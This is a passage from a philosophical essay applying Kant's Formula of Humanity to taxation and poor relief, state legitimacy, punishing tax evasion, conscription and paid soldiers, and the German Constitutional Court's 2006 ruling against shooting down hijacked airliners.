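Otteson's other, more serious argument is that the state uses taxpayers merely as means to the ends of the poor. It cannot give money to one group without taking it from another, and taxpayers, unlike people who donate to charity, have not chosen whom to help or how much to give. They have to work for an end they did not choose. Otteson denies that poverty compromises anyone's autonomy unless it results from other people's injustice. He would also reject a social contract that gave the state unlimited power to provide welfare, because people would be agreeing to restrictions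 they could not foresee. A private insurance contract is different because its limits are known in advance.

Varden (2006), in *Kant and Dependency Relations*, argues that Kant bases his defence of poor relief on the innate right to independence, not on charity. The state claims a monopoly on force and uses it to protect property. A woman with no land, money or possessions may not use force to get any, and she can get them lawfully only if someone chooses to hire her or give her something. Everything she might do therefore depends on another person's choice, which the right to independence rules out. Varden concludes that a state without guaranteed poor relief is not legitimate and that nobody has a political obligation to obey it. No private person could demand this support from another, but the state must provide it because it has forbidden her to take what she needs.

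Varden's argument is stronger, at least about extreme poverty. Charity would keep the woman alive but leave her dependent on the giver. Although no particular person may have wronged her, the law keeps her out of every house and field. If the state may use force to secure other people's independence, it is hard to see why it may not tax them to secure hers. This does not commit Kant to a large welfare state, and Varden agrees that a legitimate state need only make some means available to people who have none.

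In *Kant and the Question of Economic Inequality*, von Platz argues that Kant can allow the state to limit inequality if it threatens people's autonomy. In earlier work, James had argued that Kant's support for free markets leads to inequalities that corrupt people and make some dependent on others, while correcting them by force would violate freedom. Von Platz considers this a false choice. He compares a market to sugar crystals growing on a string. You cannot direct the individual atoms, but you can colour the crystals by adding dye to the water. Similarly, a state can shape the distribution of income through the rules of the market without deciding who gets what.

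Von Platz adds that just laws express what people will as citizens, so enforcing them is consistent with their autonomy. This will not satisfy a taxpayer who has thought about a law and still opposes it, but the standard of right requires only that the law leave her as independent as everyone else, not that she share its ends. A tax that pays for a poor woman's food and lodging can meet that standard even if the taxpayer resents paying it. James points out that Kant applied this standard inconsistently. He denied the vote to people such as hired woodcutters because they depended on others for their living, when he might have questioned the property arrangements that made them dependent.

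### Whether the Formula of Humanity has to wait for the law

Otteson says that the tax office uses taxpayers merely as means, and Varden argues in effect that without the tax we would leave the poor to be used that way. In *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010), Pallikkathayil argues that we cannot use the Formula of Humanity to settle such disputes until public law has determined who owns what.

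Her broad account of the ban covers violations of rights as well as denials of equal standing. As Kahn explains, she thinks rights become determinate only in a state, so I have to consult the law to find out whether I am violating yours. If one of our farmers ploughs the disputed strip before a court exists, we cannot say whether he is using his neighbour's land without permission or working his own. Even the lender in Kant's example can complain of losing his money only if it was his to lend.

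Pallikkathayil also argues that tests of possible consent would forbid force that Kant permits in self-defence, in compelling others to enter a state, in enforcing laws and in punishing criminals, because the people subjected to it have no chance to refuse. Kahn replies on O'Neill's behalf that force is not the basic principle behind these actions, and that some of them create the conditions in which people can give real consent. A police force, for example, makes it less likely that someone will agree to a contract at gunpoint. This is a reasonable defence of O'Neill, but it concedes something to Pallikkathayil, because if people need public law before they can really consent, a test based on consent can't be applied until that law exists.

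Pallikkathayil's claim is most plausible about property and contracts. Nobody needs a statute to know that he may not enslave his neighbour, and a statute that permitted slavery would not make it acceptable. Pallikkathayil can explain this by saying that slavery denies the slave's equal standing. The law still has to settle some questions about the body, as in Ripstein's example of someone who shouts loudly enough to startle a person at the edge of a cliff, without touching him. But the core of a person's right to his own body seems clear enough without a legislature.

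Her view implies that we cannot condemn a tax merely because it takes one person's money for another's benefit. We would first have to decide whether the law that made the money that person's property could justly have reserved part of it for the state. This makes the Formula of Humanity less useful for both attacking and defending taxes.

### The person who never agreed

Simmons is a philosophical anarchist who denies that existing states have the authority they claim over people who have not consented to them. He does not advocate violence against the state, and he may think that people often have good reasons to do what the law requires. Ripstein reports Simmons's distinction between justifying a state, by showing that its demands are morally defensible, and showing that it is legitimate, meaning that it is entitled to enforce them. Similarly, a gym can be excellent and fairly priced without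 being entitled to make people members by sending them a bill.

Staying in a country is weak evidence of consent to the state, though the state's defenders sometimes treat it as consent. Even when a worker can leave a pension plan by filling in a form, her silence is weak evidence that she agrees to it. Leaving a state is much harder, because she has to give up her home and probably her job, and then live under another state that did not ask for her consent either.

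Ripstein instead denies that the state needs the consent of someone who refuses to accept any common authority. Consent matters when an action would wrong someone without it, as taking your coat would. But the person who refuses wants to remain free to settle disputes with her neighbours by her own judgement, and they never consented to that. In Ripstein's view, her objection to public procedures amounts to claiming a right to use force against others unilaterally.

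This is a good reply to someone who has neighbours and quarrels with them about boundaries. It is weaker against a hermit who bothers no one, or villages that have settled their disputes peacefully by custom for centuries. Kant admits that such societies can exist, but says they lack law because any member may withdraw when it suits her. The anarchist may reply that withdrawal should matter only when someone uses it to wrong her neighbours.

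Even if we must all live under some state, we still need a reason to obey the particular one that taxes us. Suppose a band of robbers conquers the farmers' valley, then appoints judges, publishes its tax rates and applies them to everyone. Kant is accommodating even to rulers like these. He thinks that subjects may not rebel, that they should not inquire into how their rulers came to power, and that after a successful revolution they must obey the new government. But he allows them to criticise the government in print and to refuse orders that conflict with what he calls inner morality.

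Kant is right that many respectable states began badly, and that tearing them down might return everyone to private force. But something has to distinguish public law from a well-organised protection racket. Kant's own test of what a whole people could agree to would be a natural choice, along with Varden's condition that the state secure everyone's independence, but Kant uses that test only to tell rulers how they ought to govern. Otteson, who disagrees with Varden about almost everything else, also thinks that people who value freedom for Kant's reasons should be able to resist a state that destroys it.

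A state's borders raise another difficulty because they bind outsiders who had no part in making them, even if its laws represent everyone inside. Kant saw that states are in a state of nature with one another and wanted them to form a union. Until they do, a state's claim to its land seems one-sided in much the same way as the farmer's fence.

### Punishing the tax evader

Suppose a man hides his income and evades £10,000 in tax. If the state finds out, it can make him pay the £10,000 with interest, which is like making him return a coat he had taken. But if the state catches only one evader in four and recovers only the tax and interest, he can expect to gain £7,500, ignoring interest, because he has a three in four chance of keeping the money. To deter someone who cares only about money, the state would have to add a fine of more than £30,000 when it catches him.

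Ripstein argues that Kant's state needs penalties beyond repayment. If it only made people repay what they took, someone could treat wronging others as an ordinary way of pursuing his ends and compensate them when required. Threats are permissible if they apply to everyone and restrict freedom no more than necessary to prevent the wrong.

But the state seems to be using the evader when it fines him to frighten other people. Kant answers that a court may never punish someone merely to promote some other good, whether for the offender or for society. It must find him guilty and deserving of punishment before anyone considers what use the punishment might have. This clearly forbids framing an innocent man to prevent a riot, but it still allows some deterrence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant said in his lectures that a ruler must punish in order to obtain security,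 and in 1989 the legal scholar Sharon Byrd showed that deterrence has a larger role in his theory than most readers had thought.

Guilt alone does not settle how severe the punishment should be. A judge could sentence our evader to twenty years because many taxpayers are watching his trial on television. He would be guilty, but most of those years would serve only to make an example of him. Kant rules this out by requiring the punishment to match the crime, like for like, whatever its effect on others. This limits how far the state can use an offender, but it is often hard to apply, and it led Kant to insist on death for murder.

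The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria objected that nobody would agree to a social contract that gave the state the power to take his life. Kant replied that the murderer, as a rational lawmaker, wills a law under which all murderers die, though as a criminal he does not agree to his punishment. One could object, as Fahmy did about the conscious jogger, that this kind of agreement gives a person no way to refuse. It seems better to defend punishment by the independence it protects, since we then don't have to pretend that the offender chose it.

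It is not obvious what punishment would match tax evasion. Kant reasoned that a thief makes everyone's property insecure and so forfeits the security of his own. Since the thief then has nothing to live on and the state will not keep him for free, Kant thought the state could put him to convict labour. If the state punished a tax evader this way, he would be doing the forced labour that Nozick compared the tax to.

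## Soldiers who are drafted, hired or sent by their own vote

A state at war may need a man to fight as well as pay taxes. It can threaten him with prison if he stays at home, pay him enough to sign up, or ask him and his fellow citizens to vote on the war and then share the fighting. He may end up in the same trench in all three cases. Kant was at least as critical of the payment as of the threat, which would probably surprise a modern reader.

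### Machines and tools

In *On Perpetual Peace*, Kant argues that states should abolish their standing armies over time. He says an army that is always ready alarms the neighbours, who enlarge their own, until peace costs more than a short war and rulers attack someone to end the expense. He adds that a state which hires soldiers to kill and die appears to use them as "mere machines and tools", which he thinks is hard to reconcile with the rights of humanity in our own person. He makes an exception for citizens who voluntarily train with weapons from time to time to protect themselves and their country.

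In the original German, Kant wrote of men "taken into pay", so his complaint covers even a soldier who gladly signed up for the wage. This is puzzling because Kant did not object to hiring people as such. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that a man who repairs a house for money is an end as well as a means, since he agrees to the work for a purpose of his own. The hired soldier also has his own purpose, but he agrees in advance to risk his life, and to take other people's, whenever his employer decides. A householder has no such power over a repairman.

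Kant condemned even more firmly the lending of troops to another state for money, because it treats subjects as things to use up at will. Britain, for example, hired about 30,000 German soldiers to fight the American rebels. The soldiers had no quarrel with the rebels, and the fees went to the soldiers' princes.

The exception for citizens who train covers only voluntary training for defense. It does not justify a compulsory militia, let alone drafting men for a war abroad, so Kant needed another argument for that.

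### The right to send citizens to war

In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant asks what right a state has to use its own subjects in a war. He first sets out an argument that he suspects kings dimly have in mind. A farmer may eat his potatoes and kill his hens, because there would be far fewer of them without his work. Most of a king's subjects likewise owe their existence to the order he maintains, so he may lead them into battle as he would take them hunting.

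Kant answers that this argument might hold for hens, which people can own. But a citizen is a "co-legislative member of the state", as quoted in Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism*, and so is an end as well as a means. The state may therefore order him into danger only if he has freely assented, through his representatives, both to waging war in general and to each particular declaration of war.

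This is stricter than the test of possible consent that Kant applied to a war tax. Kant does not explain why soldiers should get more protection than taxpayers, but the difference is easy to defend, because a state can refund a tax but cannot bring back a dead soldier.

The condition rules out a standing law that lets a president send conscripts wherever he likes, since that would be assent only to war in general. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant described an absolute monarch as one who can have a war just by saying there shall be one, and he counted the British king among them, despite Parliament. American presidents sent conscripts to Korea without a declaration of war, and to Vietnam under a 1964 resolution that Congress passed almost unanimously and that left most of the decisions to the president. Congress also kept paying for both wars. Kant might count this as assent,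 because he says a parliament may resist a government by refusing it money. But deciding whether to cut off money for troops already in the field is different from deciding whether to send them.

It is also unclear who counts as a representative. If a king who makes laws in the people's name could also assent on their behalf to his own war, the condition would not constrain him. Kant's case for republics in *On Perpetual Peace* makes the stronger assumption that the people who decide on a war, or the voters they answer to, will bear its burdens. He expects citizens to hesitate before voting for a war because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt, whereas a ruler who owns the state would keep his banquets and his hunting.

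Kant's restrictions on voting fit badly with the condition that citizens freely assent to a war before the state sends them to fight. He denied the vote to women, servants and most hired labourers, and the armies of his day recruited largely from poor men. If free assent requires a vote, his state could not rightfully send these men to war, and if it does not, it is hard to say in what sense they share in making the laws. It makes more sense to keep the condition and extend the vote.

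### The outvoted, the objector and the young

Suppose a parliament of 100 members, elected from districts of equal size, votes for war by 51 to 49. Each member of the majority won 51 per cent of the vote in their district by promising to fight, and no other voters want the war. Then 26 per cent of voters support it. A man among the other 74 per cent who is drafted may well question whether he ever agreed to it.

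Kant would say that only the original contract requires everyone's agreement, and that in it everyone agrees to let majorities decide particular questions. But that contract is only an idea, so the man has not actually agreed to anything. Even if he had, agreeing to a voting procedure is very different from the consent Kleingeld asks for, which is consent to being used in a particular way for a particular end.

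A better defence rests on equality. In a footnote to the same essay (translated as *Toward Perpetual Peace*), Kant says that no citizen may legally bind another without submitting to a law under which the other could bind him in the same way. The outvoted man has lost a fair vote about a shared danger if the people who outvoted him must also fight, but he can complain that they are using him if they have exempted themselves. American students could put off the Vietnam draft by staying in college, and Christopher Jehn, a former Pentagon official, writes on Econlib that young men's ways of escaping it included unwanted schooling and early marriages.

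Young people have a similar complaint. Germany ended conscription in 2011, but since January 2026 it has been sending 18-year-olds a questionnaire about their interest in military service. Men must answer it or risk a fine of up to 250 euros, according to n-tv's *Bundeswehr-Fragebogen* (2026). The duty applies to men born in 2008 or later. In February 2025, when Germans elected the parliament that imposed it, the oldest of these men were 17 and could not vote. Many of those who voted had turned 18 after 2011 and never faced a draft.

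One could answer that everyone is 18 once, so a duty imposed at that age treats people equally over their lives. This is a good argument for a duty that stays in place for generations, but a weak one for a duty that starts with men born in 2008. It helps somewhat that the German government cannot conscript anyone without another vote in parliament, because if an election comes first, some of the men concerned will have voted in it.

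The conscientious objector may have a different complaint, that no vote, however fair, could make it right for him to kill. Kant offers him little support, since he holds that an army officer may publish criticism of his orders but must still carry them out. Kant does make an exception for orders that conflict with inner morality. He never explains it, but it would be strange if it did not cover a man convinced that his orders amount to murder.

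Many states excuse pacifists but not people who object only to a particular war, and the US Supreme Court upheld this distinction in *Gillette v. United States* (1971). Kant wanted citizens to assent to each declaration of war, which suggests that they should judge wars one by one, so on his view the distinction looks backwards. A state can reply that a draft would collapse if every conscript chose his own wars. It can also reply, more persuasively, that for each man it excuses, it sends another who did not choose to go either. Requiring objectors to do civilian service for as long as conscripts serve would at least keep objection from being an easy way to avoid service, though it would not help the man sent instead.

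n-tv's *Immer mehr Verweigerungsanträge bei der Bundeswehr* (2026) reports that more and more Germans are applying to refuse military service in case conscription returns. taz's *Wehrpflicht in Deutschland* (2026) counted almost 2,500 new applications in July alone.

### Slaves, mercenaries and a hidden tax

The best-known argument about paying soldiers instead of drafting them took place in the United States during the Vietnam War. In 1969 President Richard Nixon set up a commission on ending the draft and asked Thomas Gates, a former defence secretary, to lead it. Gates replied that he opposed a volunteer force. According to Newsroom's *The economic case against conscription* (2024), Nixon said he had picked Gates for that reason, because if Gates changed his mind, a volunteer force must be a good idea.

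Gates did change his mind. According to David Henderson's Hoover Institution article (2024), the economist Milton Friedman, another member, recalled that five of the fifteen commissioners at first favoured the draft, five opposed it and five were undecided. In February 1970 fourteen recommended ending it. The fifteenth, the civil rights leader Roy Wilkins, had missed the last meetings through illness and did not sign, though he endorsed the basic idea.

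General William Westmoreland, the army's chief of staff, told the commission that he did not want to command an army of mercenaries. Friedman asked whether he would rather command "an army of slaves". Westmoreland said he didn't like to hear patriotic draftees called slaves. In a fuller version, which the blogger HKO quotes from a book, Friedman replied that he didn't like to hear patriotic volunteers called mercenaries. If they were mercenaries, he said, he was a mercenary professor, Westmoreland was a mercenary general, and they both got their meat from a mercenary butcher.

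Friedman was right that taking pay does not make someone a mercenary. But a butcher can take a day off whenever he likes, while a soldier who does so without permission may go to prison. The soldier consents once, for several years, and his government decides afterwards where he will fight. A woman who enlists in peacetime to learn helicopter repair has not agreed to take part in any particular invasion. She has almost as much need as a conscript for a rule that her representatives must approve each war.

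"Slave" is also too strong a word for a conscript, who serves for a limited time and keeps most of his legal rights. But like a slave, he must serve whether or not he consents.

The economists on the commission objected, more precisely, that the draft is a hidden tax. Suppose a man would join the army for no less than $40,000 a year, and the army drafts him and pays him $15,000. He gets $25,000 less than the least he would have accepted. This is equivalent to the government paying him $40,000 and taxing him $25,000, except that the tax never appears in its budget.

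The President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force (1970) put this hidden tax at $2 billion a year, an average of $3,600 for each draftee and each man who had enlisted only because he expected to be drafted. About $1.5 billion of it was civilian pay these men had given up, and the rest was the extra money needed to persuade them to volunteer. With ordinary income tax added, they were paying 51 per cent of what they could have earned as civilians, more than three times the rate for comparable men outside the army. Rohlfs (2012), in *The Economic Cost of Conscription*, used young men's decisions to attend college or to enlist to estimate the draft's cost for the marginal recruit at about $115,000 in 2009 money.

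The commission found the same idea in Benjamin Franklin, who had objected two centuries earlier to Britain's practice of forcing merchant sailors into its navy. He calculated that the navy paid a sailor 25 shillings a month, 50 less than he could have earned on a merchant ship. Franklin asked whether it was just for the rich to compel the poor to fight for rich people's property, at whatever wage the rich thought fit.

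Hiding the cost also affects how armies treat their men. Jehn argues that because conscripts seem cheaper than they are, governments use too many of them. Kant feared that states would use soldiers as machines, and the German economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen described commanders who took better care of cannons than of soldiers. In a passage from 1850 that Econlib prints alongside Jehn's article, he complained that they would sacrifice a hundred young men to save one cannon. The treasury had to pay for a new cannon, but it could replace the men with a conscription order.

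The hidden tax is a good measure of what conscripts lose, but it doesn't capture everything wrong with forcing them. A man who would have joined for $14,000 pays no tax when the army drafts him at $15,000, but the army still took him without asking for his consent. A pacifist who would not fight for any sum has the strongest complaint, and the calculation cannot give a figure for his loss.

### Who volunteers

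Critics of the commission expected a volunteer army to consist of poor men, disproportionately Black. The commission answered that army pay already attracted men with bad prospects, so raising it would mostly bring in men with better ones. It predicted that Black soldiers would make up 18 per cent of the army's enlisted men without a draft, compared with 17 per cent with one. By the early 1980s the actual share was about a third.

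It also answered on moral grounds that turning away Black recruits who preferred the army to their other options would be prejudiced or paternalistic, and that the country should instead end discrimination in civilian life. This is right about the recruit, who gains nothing if the recruiting office closes. But the government that should end discrimination is also the employer that recruits more easily while discrimination lasts.

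Others worried that voters would start wars more readily if volunteers did the fighting, the reverse of Kant's argument for republics. The commission thought it absurd that anyone would decide whether to go to war based on how the army recruited. It also pointed out that the president could increase draft calls on his own under the existing system, but would need a vote of Congress to draft anyone after its reform. That would bring the country closer to Kant's condition, at least in a war too big for volunteers. In smaller wars, most voters could approve the fighting knowing that neither they nor their children would have to do it.

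A model by the economist Patrick Warren suggests that neither conscription nor a volunteer army always leads to fewer wars. He finds more wars under pure conscription when a government needs only weak support to start one, and more with volunteers when it needs strong support. A plausible explanation is that a draft divides people more sharply. Those with little to lose may support even a poor war, while those with a lot to lose oppose even a good one, so it is easy to find a small bloc in favour but hard to build a large one.

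### Letters, call-ups and signing bonuses

Germany is currently using requests, pay and mild threats to recruit soldiers. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Tyskland vurderer verneplikt igjen* reports that the authorities had contacted about 300,000 young people and gained only 530 recruits as a result. Overall recruitment has gone better. Applications for military careers rose by 24 per cent to about 38,500 in the first part of 2026, and the number who entered service rose by 13 per cent to about 11,000, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Flere unge søker seg til det tyske forsvaret* (2026).

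Germany's armed forces had almost 190,000 members by November, as Haberler's *Almanya Savunma Bakanı Pistorius zorunlu askerliğe gerek kalmayabileceğini söyledi* (2026) reports, against a target of 260,000 by 2035. Deutschlandfunk's *Soldatinnen und Soldaten* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said Germany did not need conscription for now. But compulsion is growing a little, since compulsory medical examinations will start nationwide in July 2027, even for men with no interest in serving, according to n-tv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026).

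Ukraine, which has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since 2022, relies much more on force. In 2025 it could draft men from the age of 25, and its parliament voted every ninety days to renew the mobilisation. That is close to what Kant asked for, although Ukrainians had elected that parliament in 2019 and could not hold a new election under martial law. Many men were still unwilling to serve. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the incoming defence minister, told parliament that the authorities were looking for about two million people who had avoided the draft, and that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. In 2025 Ukraine also began offering men aged 18 to 24, whom it does not draft, one million hryvnias (roughly $24,000) for a year's service.

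Russia drafted about 300,000 men in the autumn of 2022 and has since relied mainly on money to find soldiers for the war. In 2024 the federal signing bonus rose to 400,000 roubles, and the city of Moscow added 1.9 million. An offer of 2.4 million roubles is a year's pay for a man who earns 200,000 a month, but five years' pay for a man who earns 40,000. As might be expected, counts of the dead by the BBC and the Russian outlet Mediazona show that poor regions such as Tuva and Buryatia have lost a far larger share of their men than Moscow has.

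Offering men a bonus still respects their choice in a way that drafting them does not. Of two equally poor men in Tuva, one may be desperate for money while the other has a sick mother or thinks the war is wrong. The second man can refuse the bonus and stay at home, but a draft could take them both.

However, the first man may be desperate partly because of the state now recruiting him. If Varden is right that a legitimate state must ensure that its citizens do not depend on other people's choices for a living, the state owed him another way to support himself before it invited him to risk his life. Hired workers with few alternatives may have a similar complaint, but their employer usually has no duty to provide others.

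A draft that really fell on all classes would be better in this respect, because ministers' sons would also have to fight and voters would have the reason to hesitate that Kant wanted. It would still force people to fight, so it is justified only if their representatives have freely approved the war and volunteers alone cannot fight it. Under those conditions, it seems fairer than leaving the fighting to people from the poorest regions. If enough people will volunteer for decent pay, there is no good reason to force anyone, and most real drafts have let the well-off escape.

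Russia's bonuses are harder to defend than this comparison suggests. Russia had no freely elected parliament that could have refused the war, and a decree of September 2022 extends soldiers' contracts until the government declares the mobilisation over. A man who signs for one year may therefore be unable to leave when the year ends. Ukraine's one-year contract is much better in this respect, because it lets the recruit decide again once he knows what the war is like.

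## The hijacked airliner and the German Constitutional Court

In January 2005 a German law gave the defence minister the power to have the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with its passengers aboard. Unlike soldiers, airline passengers do not expect that their state may send them to their deaths. Parliament had passed the law in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a smaller incident in Germany. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. Police cleared the city centre while two fighter jets followed him. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after making the call.

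Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act made shooting a last resort. The air force first had to observe the plane, warn it and try to redirect it, and could then force it off course or fire warning shots. If these measures failed, the minister could order pilots to shoot it down, but only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and that nothing else would stop him. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in case 1 BvR 357/05.

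### Two grounds

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* gives two reasons. The first concerns federal powers. Germany's states, the Länder, are responsible for most policing, and the country's constitution, the Basic Law, restricts what the armed forces may do at home. Apart from defending the country, they may help the Länder with a natural disaster or a "grave accident". The court accepted that this includes an accident that is almost certain but has not happened yet. But *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the court's press release, explains that soldiers helping the police may use only the kinds of means that police forces have, which do not include missiles. In an emergency affecting several Länder, only the federal government as a whole may send in the armed forces. The Act would usually have left this decision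 to one minister, because there would rarely be time to consult the others.

The first ground was enough to strike down the law, but Lepsius points out in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that parliament could have removed that obstacle by amending the Basic Law. The court's second ground was that shooting down innocent passengers violates their dignity. Because the Basic Law forbids amendments that affect human dignity, no parliamentary majority could then authorize such a shooting.

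### The object formula

The first article of the Basic Law makes human dignity inviolable but does not define it. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed that the state violates a person's dignity when it reduces him to a mere object. The court adopted this idea, which German lawyers call the object formula. In an earlier ruling that Lepsius quotes, the court said that the state must not make anyone its "mere tool", because each person must always be an end in himself.

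The object formula is recognisably Kant's Formula of Humanity, but it limits what the state may do, while Kant addressed his principle to everyone. The object formula also covers treating people as objects without using them for anything.

In a 1970 case about secret surveillance, the court admitted that the formula can only indicate a general direction, because the law often makes people submit regardless of their interests. If the formula were applied literally, anyone who paid taxes unwillingly could complain that the state was treating them as an object. The court therefore asks whether the treatment calls into question a person's standing as a subject, someone with rights and a will of their own.

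In the court's view, section 14(3) did this to passengers and crew. The passengers and crew have already lost control over their lives to the hijackers, and they cannot escape the missile. The court held that when the state then decides on its own that they will die, it kills them "as a means to save others" and denies them the value that every human being has.

Hijackers are different because they chose to attack and can save themselves at any time by turning away or landing. The court thinks holding them responsible for their attack respects them as subjects. This explanation fits someone like the man over Frankfurt less well, because he may have been too confused to be responsible for much. If he had been about to crash into a crowded building, most of us would still have let the air force shoot him down, presumably because he was the one endangering everyone else.

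### Consent and sacrifice

Some defenders of the Act argued that people who board a plane accept that the state may shoot it down if hijackers turn it into a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction", and surely people don't have this in mind when they buy a ticket. But Kant tested laws by asking whether a whole people could agree to them, and that test offers a better defence of the Act.

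Suppose a plane with 150 people on board may be heading for an office tower with 3,000 people inside. If it is, the passengers will die whether or not the air force fires, so firing saves 3,000 lives. If it is not, firing kills 150 people who would have landed safely. On average, firing therefore saves more lives than it takes whenever the probability of an attack is above 150 in 3,150, or about 5 per cent. A citizen who did not know whether she would be in the plane or the tower might agree to a law that required the minister to fire in all such cases.

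But under that law he would shoot down planes that were 90 per cent likely to be harmless. Many people who agreed to it in the abstract would want to withdraw once they were on board, when they no longer could. Section 14(3) demanded much more certainty, but a minister might not have been able to get it. A pilots' association told the court that even in perfect weather an interceptor pilot can learn little about what is happening in another plane, and that one can usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. Lepsius adds that planes quite often lose radio contact for innocent reasons.

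Others argued that citizens must, if necessary, give up their lives for the community. The court left open whether anyone could owe such a sacrifice when attackers are trying to destroy the state itself. It held that section 14(3) dealt with crimes and accidents, which do not threaten the state's existence even if the criminals have political motives. Because the ruling leaves the question open for wartime, a government might try to get around it by calling a terrorist attack a war, although according to Lepsius the court had refused to stretch the word "defence" that far.

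### Whether the state uses the passengers

The court's claim that the state kills the passengers as a means seems false, taken literally. On Kerstein's account, that would require the state to intend the passengers' presence to help save the people in the tower, and their presence does not help. If they could all parachute out, the air force could fire with a clear conscience and the tower would be just as safe. The man on the footbridge is different, because the train stops only if it hits him.

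The passengers are not really an obstacle either, because they do not block the missile the way the spectator at the concert blocks the usher. Some defenders of the Act said the passengers were part of the weapon, which would make them an obstacle, but the court replied that this view treats human beings as part of a thing. The passengers' deaths look more like a side effect, similar to the deaths of bystanders when a pilot bombs enemy soldiers.

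One could object that anyone who blows up a full cabin must intend the deaths of the people inside. Even if that is right, the passengers' deaths are of no use to the state. In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), the American philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished between harming people to profit from their presence and harming them to get them out of the way, and thought the first was harder to justify. A state that shoots down the airliner does not profit from the passengers' presence.

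However, the court does not need to say that the state uses the passengers, because killing someone can be wrong even if his death serves no purpose. The British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release fumes that would kill a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Most people think it would be wrong to make the gas, although the sixth patient plays no part in the cure. The object formula can explain why, since the doctors would be deciding that he must die for the others, though he has not endangered them and has no chance to refuse. Pallikkathayil's broad reading of Kant would also cover this case if the decision denies the patient's equal standing.

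But the sixth patient would have lived if the doctors had done nothing, whereas the passengers will probably die anyway. The court answers that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however long she has left. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a dying person's life is worth less, but it does not fully answer someone who values all lives equally and points out that not shooting down the plane will save none of the passengers.

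The stronger reply is that officials can rarely know that passengers are doomed. The fourth plane hijacked on 11 September crashed in Pennsylvania, possibly because people on board fought back. The man over Frankfurt landed safely. The court used this uncertainty to support its conclusion, but the conclusion did not depend on it. The ban is much harder to defend if we stipulate that everyone on board will certainly die within minutes, but the court was judging a statute, which has to work without such stipulations.

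The court was also less strict about people who might die under falling wreckage. It allowed the state to fire in some cases if only hijackers are on board, but said that the minister must consider the danger to people below. Witnesses had told the court that the air force should not fire if debris was certain to injure or kill people in a densely populated area. Someone under the wreckage is as innocent as a passenger, and the rescue does not need either of them. The most obvious difference is that the person on the ground may survive, whereas a statute that lets the state shoot down a full airliner authorises an act that is almost certain to kill innocent people.

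### The people in the tower

A woman working in the tower might feel that the court has abandoned her. She is as innocent as the passengers, and the court notes that people in the target area typically cannot get out of the way. The Basic Law obliges the state to protect her life, and Otto Schily, the interior minister at the time of the Act, cited this duty in the Act's defense. She may suspect that the court cares more about keeping the state free of guilt than about saving her.

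The court replies that the duty to protect usually lets the state choose the means, and that even if only one means would work, the state may use it only if the constitution allows it. The duty not to kill is different because the state can always fulfil it by not firing. Similarly, a hospital must try to save its patients, but it does not breach that duty by refusing to take a healthy visitor's organs.

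The court is less convincing when it says that shooting down the plane denies the passengers the state's protection, since in the worst case the state can no longer protect them. But the state can still refrain from killing them. It can also do a good deal to protect the woman in the tower by screening passengers at airports, trying to divert the plane and evacuating buildings, as the police did in Frankfurt.

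These measures may fail, and she may then die because the state obeyed the ban. Lepsius says the court in a way denied parliament the right to make tragic choices. Someone will still have to decide whether to fire, but he will have no legal authority to do it.

### Later rulings and drones

The court later revised part of the first ground. In 2012 its two senates, sitting together, decided that the armed forces may use military weapons in a grave accident at home, but only in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. In 2013 the court confirmed that in an emergency affecting several Länder the whole government must decide, even if time is short, and struck down the clause that let the defence minister act alone. Neither ruling changed the dignity ground, so parliament still may not authorise the air force to shoot down an airliner carrying innocent people.

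Drones do not raise this problem, and the court said in 2006 that attacking an unmanned aircraft violates nobody's dignity. Until 2026, however, the Act let the armed forces do little more to a drone than force it away or make it land, threaten to shoot and fire warning shots. The German government's bill to amend the Act, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), proposed letting them use weapons or devices such as jammers against drones to prevent a grave accident, and gives the example of a drone attack on a crowd at a large public event. It would also let the defence ministry delegate the decision in a regional emergency, without consulting the interior ministry first.

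Parliament passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026 as the *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it, as did the far-right AfD (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, let it through in March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026).

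The new power may make little difference. At a committee hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 22. Sitzung* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Gauseweg said that an attack on a nuclear power station or a dam might count as a catastrophe, but that an attack on critical infrastructure in general would not. He thought the change was either symbolic or a worrying step towards mixing police and military work. A police union representative objected that most drones are a matter for the police.

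The debate has continued since drones appeared over Munich airport and a drone carrying explosives attacked the airport in Leipzig. Some politicians and lawyers want to widen the legal meaning of "defence" or amend the constitution. Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, argues that neither is necessary if the police and the armed forces practise together for such crises. Parliament can decide either way, as long as it does not reintroduce the power to kill innocent passengers.

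### The pilot on trial

The German lawyer and writer Ferdinand von Schirach put a similar case on stage in *Terror* (2015). Lars Koch, a fictional air force major, has disobeyed orders and shot down an airliner carrying 164 people because a hijacker was flying it towards a football stadium with 70,000 people inside. He is on trial for murder, and the audience decides the verdict. When German television showed a film of the play in October 2016, about 87 per cent of the viewers who voted acquitted him. Theatre audiences have usually acquitted him too, but by smaller margins.

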